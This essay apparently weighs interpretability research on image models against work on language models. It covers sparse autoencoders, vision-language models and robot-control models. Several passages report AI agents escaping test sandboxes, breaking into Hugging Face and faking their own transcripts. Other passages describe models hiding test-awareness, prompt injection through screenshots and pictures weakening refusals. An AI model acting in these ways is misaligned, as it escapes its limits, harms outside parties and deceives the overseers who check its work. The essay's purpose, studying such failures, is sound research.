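A blunter version appeared in March 2024, in a comment on the article that introduced Joseph's toolkit for image models. The article had called interpretability for data other than language crucial, because the most capable systems would handle such data. The commenter found "crucial" an odd word because, in their view, mechanistic interpretability hadn't yet done anything useful in any domain. They compared the argument to studying how to build fusion power plants outside the United States because many countries will eventually need them, when the main obstacle is showing that fusion power works at all.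 They also asked why a method that solved the problem for language would fail on images. Still, they thought it sensible to check occasionally that such a method worked on images, and considered spreading research over several domains a reasonable bet. Joseph mostly agreed, and said the comment might change how the project presented itself.

The commenter was probably Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Elsewhere, Greenblatt wrote that mechanistic interpretability probably has to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful, and that it seemed very far from doing so. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, opens with much the same position and adds that existing work fails to explain much of models' performance.

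Greenblatt also suggested what would count as success for research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One option was a practical task that showed they worked. The other was to explain a small part of a realistic language model so well that the same method, applied to the whole model, would preserve more than 75 per cent of its training compute. Let $L(C)$ be the prediction error of a model trained with compute $C$, and let $L_s$ be the error after researchers replace the model's parts with their explanations. The share they have preserved is

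$$r = \frac{L^{-1}(L_s)}{C}$$

where $L^{-1}(L_s)$ is the compute that would normally produce an error of $L_s$. The bar is higher than it looks. If error falls with compute as $C^{-0.05}$, which is about the rate that researchers measured in early language models, then $r = (L_s/L)^{-20}$. An explanation that raises the error by 1.5 per cent gets 74 per cent and just fails, and one that raises it by 10 per cent gets 15. InceptionV1 mostly recovered its performance with handwritten curve detectors, but "mostly" could still be a long way below this standard.

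In the fusion analogy, if nobody has shown that fusion works, engineers should build the first reactor wherever that is easiest. The commenter gives no reason to think that language models are the easiest place to show that interpretability works. In a later reply, the commenter even accepted demonstrations in testbeds, as long as a method did some specific thing better than existing ones. An audit of an image classifier's neurons that reliably exposed planted flaws would have been a fair answer.

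Casper's team had run roughly that test the year before, and looking at neurons helped very little. More encouraging results have since come from language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents their tool for turning activations into prose and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned language model from start to finish. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is the kind of evidence the commenter asked for, although one benchmark doesn't prove that interpretability works. It also makes a first demonstration on images less valuable than it would have been in 2024.

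### Agents that misbehaved in 2026

Nanda's claim that the danger lies in language-based agents was mostly a forecast at the time. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude has also taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, according to an October 2026 report listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* page.

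*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews what OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator, published about the break-in. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful fakes in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out having missed better ones. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't occur in METR's 91 pages. The investigators couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

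Henry concludes that no one examined the model's internals, partly because the tools for interpreting an episode like this are immature. That seems right, but a simpler tool might have been enough. OpenAI says its system for monitoring what agents write as they reason would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. The incident is strong evidence that language agents can do real harm, but weaker evidence that stopping them required looking inside the model.

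The case for looking inside models depends on how long their written reasoning stays informative. Greenblatt once gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate research while still unable to do any substantial planning within a single pass through the network, the computation that produces one token. Such a system would have to write down its plans, where monitors could read them. Recent models are moving away from this. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

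Tests of behaviour have a related weakness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found signs that it sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, that is poor evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't suspect one. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei likened testing a model for deceit through conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists.

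### What Anthropic's team now wants

Lindsey's update, published on 3 December 2026, describes a change of direction for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

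One of the two main jobs is to monitor misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. The team wants methods that read activations directly, so that overseers can check more than the model's answers and written reasoning. The other job is to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions that their instructions forbade. After such incidents, investigators need to find out what the model was "thinking", or what in its situation led to the decision, and explain this to the public.

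Neither job involves image models. On its *Research* page, Anthropic describes the team's subject as how large language models work. The team's list does include some basic science, including how models generalise from their training, and a discovery made in image models could most easily contribute there. One company's list is also a poor guide to what the whole field needs. University groups can't study Claude's activations as Anthropic's staff can, so they might reasonably leave urgent forensic work to the people with access. But they could do their slower work just as well on an open language model.

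### Which jobs can an image model rehearse?

Only some of the work that safety teams do has a close equivalent in an image classifier, so whether image models lack what matters depends on the task.

| Task | Possible with an image model? | What the rehearsal would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether an explanation accounts for a network's output | Yes, sometimes more precisely than with text | Outputs that depend on a long series of earlier steps |
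| Locate a planted trigger | Yes, as Casper and colleagues did with twelve | A model that tries to hide the flaw |
| Compare a model before and after further training | Yes | Changes in goals or character |
| Trace a bad output to faulty training data | Yes, for simple errors | The effect of instructions and context |
| Catch a network that responds differently under inspection | Partly, with the altered networks of Geirhos and colleagues | A network that infers for itself that someone is inspecting it |
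| Find out what an agent is aiming for | Partly, in networks that play video games from pixels | Aims the agent could misreport |
| Detect a lie | No | |
| Read an unspoken suspicion or plan | No | |

Tracing a bad output to its cause is the most useful of these for Anthropic's purposes. If a classifier labels every dog standing on snow a husky, a researcher can look for a snow feature that raises the husky score, find the training photographs responsible, remove them, retrain the network and see whether the error goes away. The investigation of why Claude answered an English prompt in Russian proceeded in much the same way, from an odd output to a suspected cause and then to faulty training examples. But a classifier sees one picture and gives one answer, while an agent's decision can also depend on its instructions and on a hundred earlier commands.

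Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that they mislead anyone who runs feature visualization on them. This is closer to deception than it might seem, and an auditor could practise on one of these networks. But the researchers added the part that detects the inspection, and it responds to unnatural images. A language model that detects a possible test does so from clues in the situation, such as company emails that are a little too convenient. A tool that finds the detector in the altered networks might not help find how a language model recognizes a test.

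A network can have a goal without using language. For example, a network might learn a platform game from pixels, on levels where a coin is always at the far right. It may learn to reach the coin, or just to run right. Researchers can look for the difference inside the network, predict what it will do, and then move the coin to test the prediction. This is decent practice for finding a mistaken goal, and it shows that the critics' third premise is too broad if it covers every network that takes in images. But such an agent can't state a goal, so researchers can't use it to practise comparing a stated goal with a real one.

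Researchers also can't study unspoken plans in image classifiers, though for a different reason. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to put activations into words starts from copies of the language model under study. An image classifier doesn't produce words, so a copy of it can't describe anything. Researchers could attach a language model to describe the classifier's activations, but the classifier would still have no plan to describe.

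Researchers can also use small language models for every job that an image model can do. *AuditBench* alone has 56 language models with hidden behaviours, and anyone can finetune an open model and compare it with the original. For the jobs in the top half of the table, an image model is a second option with some advantages in precision. The critics' case requires only that image models are seldom the better choice, even if they are useful.

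### Do the methods depend on the kind of data?

One reply is that the basic methods work on any network, so effort spent on images isn't wasted. Joseph's article tests this by applying standard language-model tools to vision transformers, with mixed results.

One such tool is the logit lens. It takes the network's internal state partway through, skips the remaining layers, and asks what the final layer would make of it:

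$$z_{\ell,i} = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell,i})$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, "norm" rescales it, and $W$ holds the weights that normally produce the output. In a language model, the scores $z_{\ell,i}$ show which word the model would predict next if it stopped at layer $\ell$. The kind of vision transformer Joseph studied applies $W$ only to one extra position, which gathers information from all the patches, but Joseph applied it to the patches themselves. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches mostly got the label for a cat and the toilet's patches the label for a toilet, although the network had learned only to give one label to a whole picture. The lens also showed that the network classified the cat as a dog until quite a late layer.

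Another tool, activation patching, replaces one internal value with its value from a different run and records what changes. Replacing part of one attention head's output was enough to switch a prediction from tabby cat to Border collie.

Other tools don't carry over as well. Language models contain induction heads, which look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. This relies on text having an order and on attention in these models only looking backwards. In an ordinary vision transformer, every patch can attend to every other, so there is no "after" to copy from. Images also have no standard vocabulary. Joseph's example is a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch" or "bird".

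So methods that swap values and measure the effect seem to work largely regardless of the type of data, while methods that rely on word order or a fixed vocabulary don't. This gives defenders of image work only limited support. If a method works equally well on both kinds of model, researchers lose nothing by developing it on language models and checking it on images afterwards, as the fusion commenter suggested. If it works on only one kind, developing it on images won't help with language. Defenders would also have to argue that some general methods are easier to discover on images.

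Another reader made that claim in the same discussion, arguing that image generators are small and their correct outputs are known. The size argument has weakened as small language models have become cheap to train. Exact outputs and finely adjustable pictures are still useful for some questions, such as whether a tool recovers a continuous quantity like an angle. It is harder to see how they would help someone trying to detect suspicion.

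Vision-language models also give the critics some support. These models usually have an adapter that converts an image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) traced this visual information into the language model and found language features that represent it in the middle and later layers. Researchers who can already interpret those features can learn part of what an image contains without a separate method for vision. But the early layers match the image encoder less well, and the language model's features won't reveal what the encoder discarded, which matters for agents that act on screenshots.

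### What if the architecture changes again?

InceptionV1 was a sensible choice when researchers began studying it, but most of the field later moved to transformers. The same could happen to today's language models. Nanda wrote that one of the questions that made image circuits interesting to him was how much reverse-engineering work would be wasted if people switched to another architecture.

Studying image models protects against a change in architecture less than one might expect. A vision transformer has nearly the same architecture as a language model, which is why so many tools carry over, so a change that made one obsolete could well affect the other. InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, is different, but few people expect the next generation of agents to use that architecture. Methods transfer more easily between image and language models that are similar, but that similarity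 also reduces the protection that studying image models provides.

A method that has already worked on several different kinds of network might be more likely to survive a change in architecture. A convolutional classifier is easy to add to the set of test networks, and if the method fails on it, the failure could reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed. Language models that don't use standard attention could serve the same purpose. Concern about architecture is a reason to vary the architecture, and switching from text to images is only one way to do that, often an indirect one.

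The worry also matters more over longer periods. A team whose work has to be useful within 18 months can mostly assume that it will be working with models similar to the ones it has now.

### How much does time pressure matter?

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but expected it to take five to ten years for interpretability to diagnose advanced models reliably. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

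Work on an image testbed adds a step, because someone has to adapt the method to language models afterwards. A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Suppose a method is useful only if it is ready before some critical moment, which is equally likely to arrive in any given month and is on average $\tau$ years away. If adapting the method takes an extra $d$ years, its expected value falls by a factor of

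$$e^{-d/\tau}$$

If the average wait is two years and adapting takes six months, the factor is 0.78, so an image testbed would have to be about 28 per cent more productive to make up for the delay. If the average wait is ten years, 5 per cent would be enough. Time pressure therefore counts against image work, but a large advantage elsewhere could outweigh it.

If the deadline is fixed, a project that finishes after it is worth nothing, but this is true of slow work of every kind. A three-year attempt to reverse-engineer a language model would miss an 18-month deadline, like a three-year study of InceptionV1. Taken strictly, the argument from urgency favours quick, applied projects over basic research. Most of the basic research it counts against today is on language models, because most of the researchers work on them. Critics who still support basic research on language models need some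 reason other than urgency to oppose it on vision models.

### The next researcher and the whole field

The remaining reply is an argument for diversification. Even if each image project is less promising than the average language project, a field that pursues only one kind of project risks having them all fail together. Both Nanda and the fusion commenter accepted this.

How much image work the argument for variety justifies depends on how much that work's assumptions differ from those of other research. For several years, many researchers assumed that individual neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpretable and that SAEs would separate them. Training an SAE on InceptionV1 relies on the same assumption, so it would have failed for the same reasons. Wentworth's search for natural latents is a different bet because it could succeed even if SAEs turned out to be useless. For a funder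 who wants variety, the ideas behind a project therefore matter more than the kind of data it uses.

Numbers matter too, because extra researchers usually add less as a topic becomes crowded. Suppose the value of having $n_L$ people on language models and $n_V$ on image models is

$$B = w_L \ln n_L + w_V \ln n_V$$

where the weights $w_L$ and $w_V$ stand for how important each area is. One more person then adds about $w_L/n_L$ to the first or $w_V/n_V$ to the second. If language models are 20 times as important and 400 people study them, the next researcher should choose images when fewer than 20 people are working on those, and language when there are more. These figures are invented, and returns may not diminish so smoothly. A very small field can lack the shared tools that make each person productive, as vision interpretability did before Joseph's toolkit. But someone could accept that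 language models are far more important and still disagree with the critics about the next researcher, because the detour argument compares the two kinds of model and leaves out how many people already study each.

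## Does alignment risk also reach models through images?

The critics' argument is about agents built on language models, but many of those agents now take images as well as text. Some operate a computer from screenshots, and others control a robot arm from camera images. Whether this calls for vision-specific research depends on how these models process images internally.

### How a language model takes in a picture

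Most open vision-language models combine an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns patches of the picture into vectors. The connector, or adapter, maps these vectors into the language model's residual stream, and the language model processes them alongside the words of the prompt. The connector can be a single matrix, but *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) also describes larger ones with a few layers of neurons.

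*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* gives a simple example, which joins CLIP's encoder to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model with 26 layers. A picture 224 pixels square gives 256 patches, each with 588 colour values. The encoder turns each patch into a vector $v_i$ of 1,024 numbers, which also reflects the rest of the picture, and the connector computes

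$$e_i = W v_i$$

where $e_i$ has 2,304 numbers, the width of Gemma's residual stream. These 256 vectors go in before the words of the question. Attention in Gemma only looks backwards, so the words can draw on the picture, but the picture's positions can't draw on the question. Training changed only the connector, which has about 2.4 million weights.

The researchers left Gemma unchanged, so they could apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that others had trained on its text activations. Image vectors matched language features poorly in the early layers, but the match improved until around layer 18. In the remaining eight layers, the model can process the words using image information in roughly the same form as its language features.

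However, the language model never receives the details that the encoder discards. If the encoder's full output is the same for two different screenshots, the model treats them identically whatever the question, and the language model contains no trace of the difference. Training is a likelier cause of this loss than lack of space, since the encoder has 1,024 numbers for each patch of 588 values. CLIP learned by matching whole pictures with their captions, and captions leave out most details.

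Vision-specific interpretability is most clearly needed, then, for failures that begin before the connector.

### Concepts shared by pictures and words

The 2021 study *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to a concept in several forms. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) counts this among the early interpretability results that link vision and language. The 2021 study also found a weakness in CLIP, which could identify an object by a label written in the picture rather than by the object's appearance.

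Language models also share concepts between text and pictures. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet using only text, and found features that fired on pictures as well. One for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on photographs of the bridge. Another, for hidden backdoors in computer code, fired on pictures of devices with concealed cameras. This is encouraging for safety work, because the SAE learned the feature without any pictures. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar overlap in the open model LLaVA 1.5, though only as an exploratory result. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) takes steering directions from sentences and applies them when models answer questions about pictures.

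A model can share concepts between pictures and words while using different parts to process them. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues gave three models five tasks, each in a picture version and a text version. In one task, the model counted the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, the team found the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserved more than 80 per cent of the model's performance. On average, the two versions shared only 18 per cent of these parts.

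The team then swapped parts of the model between the two versions. The parts that processed the question or produced the answer could be swapped with little loss, but those that processed the picture or the list could not. The picture's activations also came to resemble those of text only in later layers, too late for the model to make full use of them when processing the words. Copying these later activations back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the two versions. The researchers had used a tool from language research to find a visual weakness and partly correct it without changing the encoder.

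The resemblance doesn't always appear by itself. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same delay in Gemma, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B the image vectors never came to fit the text SAEs at any layer. Their solution was to train the connector with an extra penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell) - e^\ell \rVert_2^2$$

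Here $e^\ell$ stands for the image vectors at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the set of penalized layers. The penalty pushes the connector to produce vectors that the text SAEs can rebuild. With Gemma 2 2B and the encoder DINOv2, it roughly tripled how often the strongest features matched something visible in the picture. When the researchers replaced "cat" with "dog" at the patches that showed the cat, the model described a dog on the couch. Such replacements scored 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.06 when the connector had ordinary training.

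Retraining the connector produces a different model, so it doesn't make the one already in use any easier for an auditor to interpret.

Kravets and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that the choice of encoder matters. They checked whether the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature was on the object. With Gemma 2 2B, the patch was on the object 93 per cent of the time for DINOv2 but only 20 per cent of the time for CLIP, where the patch that most strongly activated the "cat" feature might show only empty wall.

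Colin and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with people locating CLIP's features better than DINOv2's. The two results are probably compatible, because Colin's heatmaps showed which pixels a feature depended on, whereas Kravets's team recorded where it fired. CLIP may depend on the cat's pixels but store the information at another position. Anyone who wants to edit or monitor one object in a scene needs to know where its information is stored.

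### Pictures that change what a model does

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser by taking screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type. Anyone who controls part of the screen, through a web page or an advertisement, can put instructions there that the agent may follow. Anthropic warned about this when it released a similar tool in late 2024. Images add to the risk because a filter that scans only text will miss words inside them. But the attack works only if the encoder conveys the words well enough, so the error is in obeying them, which agents also do with plain text.

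Pictures can also weaken a model's refusals. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests that models refused as plain text and added pictures from collections of known attacks. One model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, refused only 10 of 63 such requests once a picture was added.

The researchers had measured how a harmless picture changed the residual stream at one layer, and averaged the direction of that change over many requests. They then subtracted this direction from the activations $h$:

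$$\tilde h = h - \lVert \Delta h \rVert\, \hat d$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change that a harmless picture causes for this request, and $\hat d$ is the average direction, with length 1. The model now refused 39 of the 63. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left the number at 10. Across five models, with three layers tested in each, the average direction clearly beat a random one in 13 of 15 cases.

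Harmless and harmful pictures shifted the activations in much the same direction. Much of the change therefore seems to come from adding any picture at all, perhaps because these models learned to refuse mainly from text. If so, the failure comes from the language model's safety training rather than from the vision encoder.

The drop from 63 refusals to 10 probably exaggerates the problem, because Yin and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of an answer. When they were judged by another language model instead, the models still refused 81 to 95 per cent of requests with the picture present, and the average benefit of the correction shrank from 41 percentage points to 8. This second method may be too lenient, since it also gave credit for evasive answers, but the true effect could be far smaller than the first count suggests.

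Someone who monitored only the direction that separates refused from accepted requests in text would miss most of this shift. That direction had an average cosine of 0.35 with the picture direction, so it accounts for about 12 per cent of the squared length. The two are related, since the overlap was positive in all 15 cases. Researchers can find the rest by comparing the same request with and without a picture, a small addition to the usual method. They have to repeat the measurement for each model, because the directions in LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost perpendicular.

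*Steering to Say No* (2026) adds that visual input contributes only weakly to refusals. This matters most when the words are innocent and only the picture makes the request harmful. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, studied such cases with a method they call MMDiff. They start with an SAE for the original language model and continue training it on the activations of the version that can take in pictures. Because the features keep their places in the list, the researchers can compare each feature's direction before and after:

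$$c_f = \cos\!\big(v_f^{\text{before}},\, v_f^{\text{after}}\big)$$

The method first keeps features with a low $c_f$ that are active when the model processes images. It then selects those that fire more often on unsafe requests than on ordinary questions and keep firing when neutral wording replaces the original question.

To test a feature, the team removed its direction from the activations at every layer, but only at text tokens. On PaliGemma 2, removing the top feature in each of six categories of harm cut the rate of unsafe answers by 18 to 28 percentage points and changed accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures by less than one point. Those were the best cases, and the average cut over 1,061 candidate features was a little under 10 points. With a minority of removals, the model's output collapsed instead of becoming a refusal. The team tested safety only on PaliGemma 2.

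Batra and colleagues' control experiment on another model, LLaVA-MORE, is more informative about the role of language tools. They trained an SAE from scratch instead of from a text SAE. The features that seemed most relevant to spatial questions fired on every example, and removing them had almost no effect. Removing the features that MMDiff had found lowered accuracy by about 10 points. They needed the text SAE to find the right features, and they changed a visual behaviour without editing any image positions.

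### Robots that act on what the camera shows

A vision-language-action model extends this design to robots. It takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movement commands. Some of these models produce the commands as special tokens, and others have a second network, called an action expert, that turns the language model's activations into movements.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) applied a method from language research, with few changes, to two vision-language-action models, which control robots. They checked which words each neuron's output made more likely, as Shone and Dunlap later did with language models. They then grouped neurons linked to words like "fast" or "slow" and held one group's activations at a fixed value while the robot worked. In simulation, fixing the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA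 move the arm 28 per cent further on average than fixing the "slow" ones. On a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, fixing the "slow" and "low" groups changed the arm's movements, but fixing the "fast" and "high" groups gave much the same results as no intervention. Concepts learned from words can therefore influence a robot's actions, though not reliably.

The scene often influences a robot more than the instruction does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports on more than 420,000 runs of five robot-control models. With a blank instruction, one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed 96 per cent of one set of tasks, compared with 99 per cent normally, because the scene made the task clear. On another set, where the same scene allowed several goals, a blank instruction cut its success from 99 per cent to 12 per cent. Four of the five models gave the instruction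 less weight than vision whenever the scene made the goal clear. Telling a robot to do something else may therefore fail to correct it.

Grant and colleagues then recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while it was attempting another. In the model π0.5, the arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. For two other models, the figures were 52 and 57 per cent. In tests with a real arm, the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres and replayed the old activations. In all 50 runs, the gripper closed at the old position, even if nothing was there. This shows that those activations specify a place and not an object. It doesn't show that the robot would make the same mistake unaided, since the researchers had supplied the old activations. Other researchers have found that moving objects slightly makes OpenVLA and an earlier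 model, π0, fail every time.

In such cases, the camera and encoder may have registered the object correctly, and the fault may lie in the part that chooses a movement. Studying an image classifier or a text-only model wouldn't reveal this. Tools built for language models also need adapting to robots. When Grant's team averaged activations over π0.5's 50 action positions before applying an SAE, the robot's success rate fell from 90 per cent to 3 per cent, although the SAE reproduced more than 95 per cent of the variation. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with studying models that predict how an environment will change. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, they argue that the standard software for language models has no place for actions or for a series of steps in an environment.

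*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers might separate a mistake in perception from a mistake in action. When a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, someone watching can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too soon. The method, MIND, uses SAE features whose names the team has checked on new runs. If the feature for "about to close" is active but the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports a premature decision, because the system had registered that the gripper was still too far away.

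MIND scored 0.991 at telling failed runs of π0.5 from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that used the raw activations scored 0.988, so the named features barely improved the score, although they halved the false alarms. Their main advantage is that they offer an explanation. In a test of whether the features cause movement, holding a single feature at a high value made OpenVLA's arm move in the named direction in at least 92 per cent of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts.

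### Which failures need vision research?

Most of the safety failures that researchers have traced inside these models arise after the connector. For these failures, tools from language research work with modest changes, and studying image models separately adds little. The critics are largely right about the behaviours they care about most, such as refusing harmful requests and ignoring instructions from strangers.

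A language model can work correctly and still give a wrong answer if the image encoder passes it the wrong vectors. Casper's team planted a flaw in an image classifier that made it label images containing a fork as "cicada". If an encoder had the same flaw, a language model given a picture of a fork would receive vectors for a cicada and describe one. An auditor who examined only the language model would find nothing wrong.

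| Failure | Where it probably arises | Research most likely to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A picture weakens a refusal | Language model | Language tools, with a comparison between prompts with and without the picture |
| The model misses harm that only the picture reveals | Mostly the language model, if the encoder conveys the relevant details | Text SAEs adapted to pictures |
| An agent obeys instructions shown on a screen | Language model | Language tools |
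| A robot follows the scene and neglects its instruction | Language model and action expert | Language tools adapted to movement |
| A written label overrides the look of an object | Encoder, as in CLIP | Vision interpretability |
| A small but important detail disappears from a screenshot | Encoder | Vision interpretability |
| A planted trigger makes one object register as another | Encoder | Vision interpretability |

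The failures in the last three rows are perception errors or the result of tampering, and an encoder has no aims of its own to conceal. Developers can find many of them by testing the encoder on pictures with known contents, without examining its internals. Interpretability matters more when developers don't know what to test for, as with a planted trigger. But there is much less evidence so far that encoders cause serious harm in agents than that they limit the information available to the rest of the model.

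This need justifies studying the encoders that developers build on, but not more work on InceptionV1, which isn't part of these systems. Many open models share the same few encoders. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, PaliGemma uses SigLIP, and OpenVLA combines SigLIP with DINOv2, so researchers can apply what they learn about one encoder to several systems. However, some designs process words and image patches in a single network from the first layer. These models have no separate encoder to study, so researchers would have to look for errors of perception in the same network that produces the text.

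## How were research priorities actually set?

Chris Olah, who led the work on InceptionV1, switched to language models in 2021. Most of the evidence about which kind of model makes the better testbed came later, including the auditing games on language models and the rereading of the car-and-dog circuit, so it can't explain the switch. The explanation has to come mainly from what people did and wrote at the time. Later accounts can help, but they need more caution because the people who wrote them knew how things had turned out.

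### A small group and one network

Olah spent four years at Google Brain before leading OpenAI's interpretability team. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said he settled on individual neurons after other approaches had failed. He had tried describing geometrically how a network bends its data, which worked only for trivial networks, and compressing a network's activations into fewer dimensions.

The group published its circuits work in Distill, an online machine learning journal that Olah had helped found. In 2020, Distill opened a "thread" of short articles on circuits, which grew to nine articles by nine authors. The organisers described InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons as many, but few enough for a group to work through.

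That year Olah also presented the work at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. In the slides, Olah proposed fully explaining one network and called InceptionV1 the "obvious target given our investment". The slides list many open problems, such as why polysemantic neurons form and how to extend the method to very large models, but none is specifically about language. An online channel for circuits research had over 300 members, but only about 20 were active and about 10 were working on projects, so a handful of departures could change the direction of the research.

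### The move to transformers

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped found Anthropic. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a May 2021 Financial Times article in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. This reported reason was unrelated to image models.

Distill also stopped publishing for reasons unrelated to image models. When it announced a hiatus in July 2021, its editors blamed burnout and the difficulties of running a journal (Distill, 2021). Volunteers had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, and they found it hard to mentor authors whose work they might have to reject. The editors left existing threads open to new articles, so the Circuits thread could have continued.

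In the 2021 interview, Olah explained Anthropic's choice of research by pointing to large models, which he called "probably the greatest source of AI risk in the foreseeable future". They also had problems that small models didn't. The largest language models would sometimes answer a question falsely even though they could answer it correctly when it was phrased differently, while smaller models struggled to say anything coherent. Olah estimated that safety researchers who relied on other people's models would be one to three years behind, so he wanted safety work to happen where the large models were being trained.

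This argument for studying large models includes no criticism of image models, which Olah was still enthusiastic about. He said that the same features and circuits kept forming in different image models, and that CLIP had added to the evidence for this. *Zoom In* had suggested that, if universality mostly failed, researchers should concentrate on a few models that matter to society. A year later Olah was turning to such models, although he thought the evidence for universality had grown stronger.

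Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published the first major result, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in December 2021. They wrote that language models were coming into wide use and that people kept discovering unexpected, sometimes harmful abilities in them, even years after training. They also noted that the Circuits thread had tried to reverse-engineer vision models, but nobody had made a comparable attempt on language models. They presented the project as a continuation of that thread. According to *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post about the launch, the team described it as "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread".

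The old methods didn't fit the new subject well. In InceptionV1, the weights between two neurons stay the same for every picture. In a transformer, attention heads choose which earlier words to copy information from, and the choice depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues made this manageable by removing the ordinary neurons and studying networks with at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. For a one-layer network of this kind, the scores for the next word after position $i$ are

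$$z_i = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

$t_j$ marks which word is at position $j$, $W_E$ turns the word into a vector, and $W_U$ turns vectors into scores. The first term uses only the current word, so it can encode that "Obama" often follows "Barack". In the second term, $A^h_{ij}$ is how strongly head $h$ attends to position $j$, and the matrices after it determine how the word there changes the scores. For example, a head that attends from "in" back to "keep" might raise the score for "mind". Multiplying the matrices gives tables that a person can read, much as the Circuits researchers had read weights.

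"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" focused on attention-only models, which lack the blocks of ordinary neurons that hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. This left out most of what the image researchers had studied. Elhage and colleagues reported limited success in finding interpretable neurons in those blocks, so the team had moved from image models to language models, where its best-tested method worked poorly.

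Neither the interview nor the paper compares an image project with a language project. Amodei recalled in his 2025 essay that he and Olah decided to apply interpretability to language when they left to start Anthropic, but he didn't say why they preferred it to images. Nanda did compare the two in early 2023, more than a year after the paper, and offered his conclusion as a guess.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

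A second change, at Google DeepMind, was in how researchers studied language models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, Smith and other members of the company's interpretability team announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They had also made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority, after spending much of 2024 on them.

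The team's disappointment with SAEs began with how it had measured progress. It had succeeded in reducing the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. In the six months after Bricken and colleagues published their SAE study, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs would make activations interpretable.

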